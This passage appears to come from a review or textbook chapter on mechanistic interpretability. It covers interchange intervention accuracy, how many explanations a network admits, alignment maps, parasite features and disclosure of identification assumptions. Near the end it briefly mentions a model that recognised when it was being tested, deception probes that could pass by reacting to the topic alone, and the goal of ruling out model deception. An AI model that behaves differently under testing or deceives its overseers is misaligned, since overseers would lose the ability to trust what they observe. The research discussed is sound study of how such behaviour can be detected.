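Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. There are 16 possible base inputs and 16 possible sources, so B1 has 256 swaps. With the mapping above, the answers match after all 256, so the IIA is 100%. If we assigned only the first hidden unit to B1, they would match after 168, and the IIA would be 66%.

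### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for an exhaustive search of the alternative explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 only if its two inputs differ.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network as a network of its own, and 85 of these parts computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each unit in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, which made 45,543 interpretations in total.

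The network for |x1 − x2| from earlier shows how one unit can have two labels. It computes XOR if its inputs are 0 or 1. One hidden unit is on for (1, 0), the other is on for (0, 1), and the output adds them up. We could describe the output as "at least one hidden unit is on" or "exactly one hidden unit is on". These descriptions differ only when both hidden units are on, and no input turns both on.

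Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for units in the network that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, not counting those that another mapping extended. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test could not be used to determine which one the network used.

Some of the tens of thousands of explanations in these totals differ only slightly. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, and two mappings count separately even if they place the same algorithm in different units. But two algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that the test doesn't identify the algorithm.

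The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened both hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for circuit interpretations and from 8 to 3,700 for mappings. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

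Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. Networks with three units per hidden layer had fewer explanations as the number of logic gates they computed rose from one to four, and the number of explanations didn't change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network with more to do has fewer units to spare for each task. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't predict from the toy results whether they should have more explanations or fewer.

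Another test used a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers have up to 128 units, but its last layers have only three units each, and the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in those last layers. Combining any of these circuits with the complete early layers reproduces the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many valid circuits. This is limited evidence about large networks, because the part they searched was as small as the toy networks.

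#### Evidence from language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a few studies have found alternative circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. It found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

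*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A model's decision depends on a sum of many contributions, and different sets of contributions can have nearly the same sum. Suppose three components add 3, 2 and 1 to a score, and the model answers yes if the score is above 2.5. The first component is enough by itself, but so are the other two together. As a model gets larger, the number of possible sets grows so fast that some must have nearly the same sum.

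*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits identified by different but defensible methods of analysis could not be substituted for each other. This suggests that they are not just different views of one computation.

Even the size of a circuit can depend on a cut-off the researcher chooses, so a small change in a score can look like a change of mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks that could all tell without error whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. It defined a circuit as the smallest set of units for which more than 90% of swaps succeeded. Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen of three, and one of four. With a 95% cut-off, the circuit of one language model went from two attention heads to three and back to two during the second half of training.

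### When the map does the work

So far, each variable has corresponded to a group of units. Variables in real networks often lie along directions that combine the activations of several units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the network's state in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map so that the effects of the swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The map is usually a rotation, on the assumption that the network stores each variable along its own directions.

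More flexible maps can do part of the computation themselves. Geiger and colleagues describe another algorithm for the four-bit task. Its first variable, D1, is again whether the first two bits are equal, and its second, D2, is the final answer, computed directly from all four bits. The output copies D2, so changing D1 alone has no effect on the output.

But suppose we define B1 as D1, and B2 as whether D1 and D2 agree. For the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), D1 and D2 are both yes, so B1 and B2 are also yes. We change B1 to no and keep B2 at yes. When we convert back, D1 becomes no, and D2 must also become no because B2 requires them to agree. The answer changes to no, as it did in the first algorithm. D1 still has no effect of its own. The answer changes because the map also changes D2 when we change B1.

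Geiger and colleagues present this as a legitimate translation between two ways of dividing a system into variables. They also discuss which mappings we should allow when we say a system carries out an algorithm. Philosophers have long raised a similar problem with "triviality arguments" that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the mapping is loose enough.

#### Any network, any algorithm

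Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for neural networks. If there is no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, with a perfect score. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different states in every layer.
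- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, each state can be traced to the input that produced it, so a powerful enough map can recover the input and compute what the algorithm's variables should be. After a swap, the third assumption guarantees that some state produces the required output, and the map can convert to that state. Constructing such a map requires complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

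The assumptions are fairly mild. Nikolaou and colleagues' uniqueness theorem supports the second one for transformers. The third can fail in theory, because a model with a very large vocabulary might be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, in one experiment on a larger version of the four-bit task with four short vectors instead of four bits. With a rotation-like linear map, the score for the two-variable algorithm dropped in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map (a small reversible neural network), the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location depended on the map. The most complex map also scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

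Another experiment used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second name. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

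A random network hasn't learned the algorithm, so if it gets a perfect score with a given map, a trained network's perfect score with the same map isn't evidence of learning.

### Measuring how much the map has to do

The same experiments suggest that it is more useful to ask how complex a map must be than whether one exists. Pythia's 410-million-parameter version began to learn the name task around step 3,000 of training. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score followed the model's own performance much more closely.

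This pattern makes sense if training puts the variable into a form that is easy to use. In the random network, the map has to recognise the names and compare their order. In the trained network, earlier layers may have already done much of this, so a simple map is enough. The complexity of the simplest successful map could therefore measure how much of the algorithm the network itself implements. This measure is similar to usable information, which also depends on how much computation the decoder is allowed.

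There is no clear limit on how complex a map between a network's internal state and an explanation's variables should be. We could measure complexity by the map's layers, its width or the number of examples it needs, and these measures may rank maps differently. There is also no agreed way to trade complexity against accuracy, such as deciding whether a one-layer map with 95% accuracy is better evidence than a two-layer map with 99%. Allowing only linear maps might miss real variables, because networks can store some quantities along curves.

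Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task. Low scores can be ambiguous too. For one algorithm that only copies the first input before computing the answer, every kind of map scored around 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small, since the network's state did seem to contain the first input.

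They are inclined to favour the linear hypothesis because the linear map follows the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this formally. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never agreed on an answer. Comparing trained networks with random ones, or using control tasks, helps to expose maps that do too much of the computation themselves, but neither method gives a universal limit on how complex a map can be.

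#### Linear maps can also connect unrelated directions

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that restricting maps to linear ones, or even to rotations, doesn't solve the problem. They imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They then imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

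Suppose this neuron holds −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another coordinate holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The state after "the man" is (−2, −1), and after "the woman" it is (2, −1). Both lead to "is". We choose a direction halfway between the two coordinate axes and copy the state's component along it from "the woman" to "the man". This adds 2 to both coordinates, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate now has its plural value, so the model chooses "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

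The paper uses the term "parasite feature" for a combination of one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output, where the map supplies the link between them. The researchers found parasite features in real models for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

In the invented example, changing the gender neuron alone would reveal the problem, because the output would stay the same. Real models are harder to check because two directions can influence each other through many later layers. The paper notes that it is difficult to define when two directions operate independently.

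### Living with rival explanations

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two accounts make the same correct predictions and support the same edits, someone who needs only those predictions and edits can use either account. Physicists similarly use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

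In an exchange described by Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention can activate a "dormant" pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that their explanation still allowed prediction and control. This is a good defence of using the explanation as a tool, but a weaker defence of claims about how the network works when nobody intervenes.

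Joshi and colleagues suggest that the task determines how close to unique an explanation must be. To classify states into two groups, as a monitor might, it is enough to know the coordinates up to a transformation that keeps the groups separable by a straight boundary. Steering a concept may require only the subspace that contains it, but editing a single fact requires the individual variable, separate from its neighbours.

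#### More tests

Those who need a single explanation can try to rule out the others. The simplest way is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network's input is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and the two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest doesn't rule out either one.

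Intervening on single components can distinguish the three circuits. If the input is 1 and we set A to 0, the real network still outputs 1 because of B. The circuit with only A predicts 0, so it fails. Setting B to 0 likewise rules out the circuit with only B. The circuit with both components passes, although it is the largest. In a bigger network, finding a set of interventions that rules out all the rivals is an open problem.

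A related proposal is to account for the parts that an explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to cover all of the network's states, while IIA tests only the chosen ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables, penalising maps that assume away real influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these safeguards make contrived maps less likely but don't rule them out.

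Maps can also be tested on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their IIA was low when the test sentences contained only new names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names, while the algorithm is supposed to work for any pair. Such tests could rule out many of the overfitted maps that the theorem allows, though a parasite feature that depends on a general property might still pass.

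*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds two more requirements. A circuit should use mostly the same units across examples of a task (consistency) and different units for unrelated tasks (specificity). Circuits made of large components such as attention heads met only the first requirement, and circuits made of single MLP neurons met only the second. Either kind might still reproduce a model's behaviour well.

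#### Stating the assumptions

When no test can eliminate every rival, researchers can at least say what they assumed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow this practice from econometrics, where a paper on the effect of a policy normally explains why its data can reveal that effect. They want interpretability papers to:

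1. say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each core assumption, or say what would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Their example is the GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with a person's name. To present it as the mechanism, the original study would have had to assume that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the difference between two output scores captures the behaviour. Experiments could test the first two assumptions directly.

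Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers for such statements. None had a dedicated section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score would identify the cause. Three others did this with caveats. The remaining two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly distinguished scoring well from identifying the cause.

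A second check covered 30 papers, each coded by two people. Again, none had a dedicated section. Under a strict rule, 19 papers substituted a score for an argument; under a permissive one, 26 did. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where a numbered section would not be expected to appear, so finding none adds little. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. The sample of ten is better evidence on this point, but only one person coded it, and Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random.

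Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could suggest more than the evidence established. For example, researchers might show that changing a circuit affects the output, then call it "the circuit" for the behaviour, which implies that there is no other. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mainly to unsettled terminology, and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

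A required disclosure section can't make an explanation unique and could easily become a formality, but readers can learn from it which result would overturn the claim. For the GPT-2 name circuit, one such result would be a second pathway that takes over after an intervention, and the original study found backup heads.

### How complete does an explanation need to be?

These proposals reflect a broader disagreement about what interpretability should try to achieve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. If they are right, full reverse engineering has a definite target, but the usual tests may not be able to identify it, as the XOR network's 159 perfect mappings illustrate.

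Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for the real goal and give a clear result today. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and developing more complex ones only after those fail.

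In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model that recognised when it was being tested. In that work, adding a vector to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. In July 2025, interviewer Rob Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as the hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough to "muddle through" if other safety techniques filled the gaps.

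Joshi and colleagues object that this approach still faces the problem of rival explanations. Success on a proxy task is evidence of success at the real goal only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the proxy and fail at the goal. For example, the deception probes discussed earlier might pass a test just by responding to the topic of deception. The objection seems correct, but it also applies to more ambitious methods, and a proxy task at least reveals some failures quickly.

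Others, including Hendrycks and Hiscott in 2025, doubt that reverse engineering is the right aim at all. An older online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, gives one reason, based on how well a model would perform if we replaced its parts with our explanations of them. One participant estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a very simple baseline, would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that covered 90% might therefore describe only abilities that weaker models already had, and miss whatever made the stronger model dangerous.

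The participant who defended the research found this argument compelling but did not accept that every useful explanation has to reach 99%. The important differences between two models might be concentrated in a few places, where explaining one part could be very useful. Research had also found more order, including the induction heads, than one would expect in a hopelessly tangled system. The sceptic answered that describing those heads as simply performing induction would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of what they contribute.

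All these percentages were rough estimates about models that are now old, but the point still applies to newer methods. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, for example, also lost some of the original model's performance. The two sides largely agreed that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require a nearly complete explanation, which the defender put at about 99.9%.
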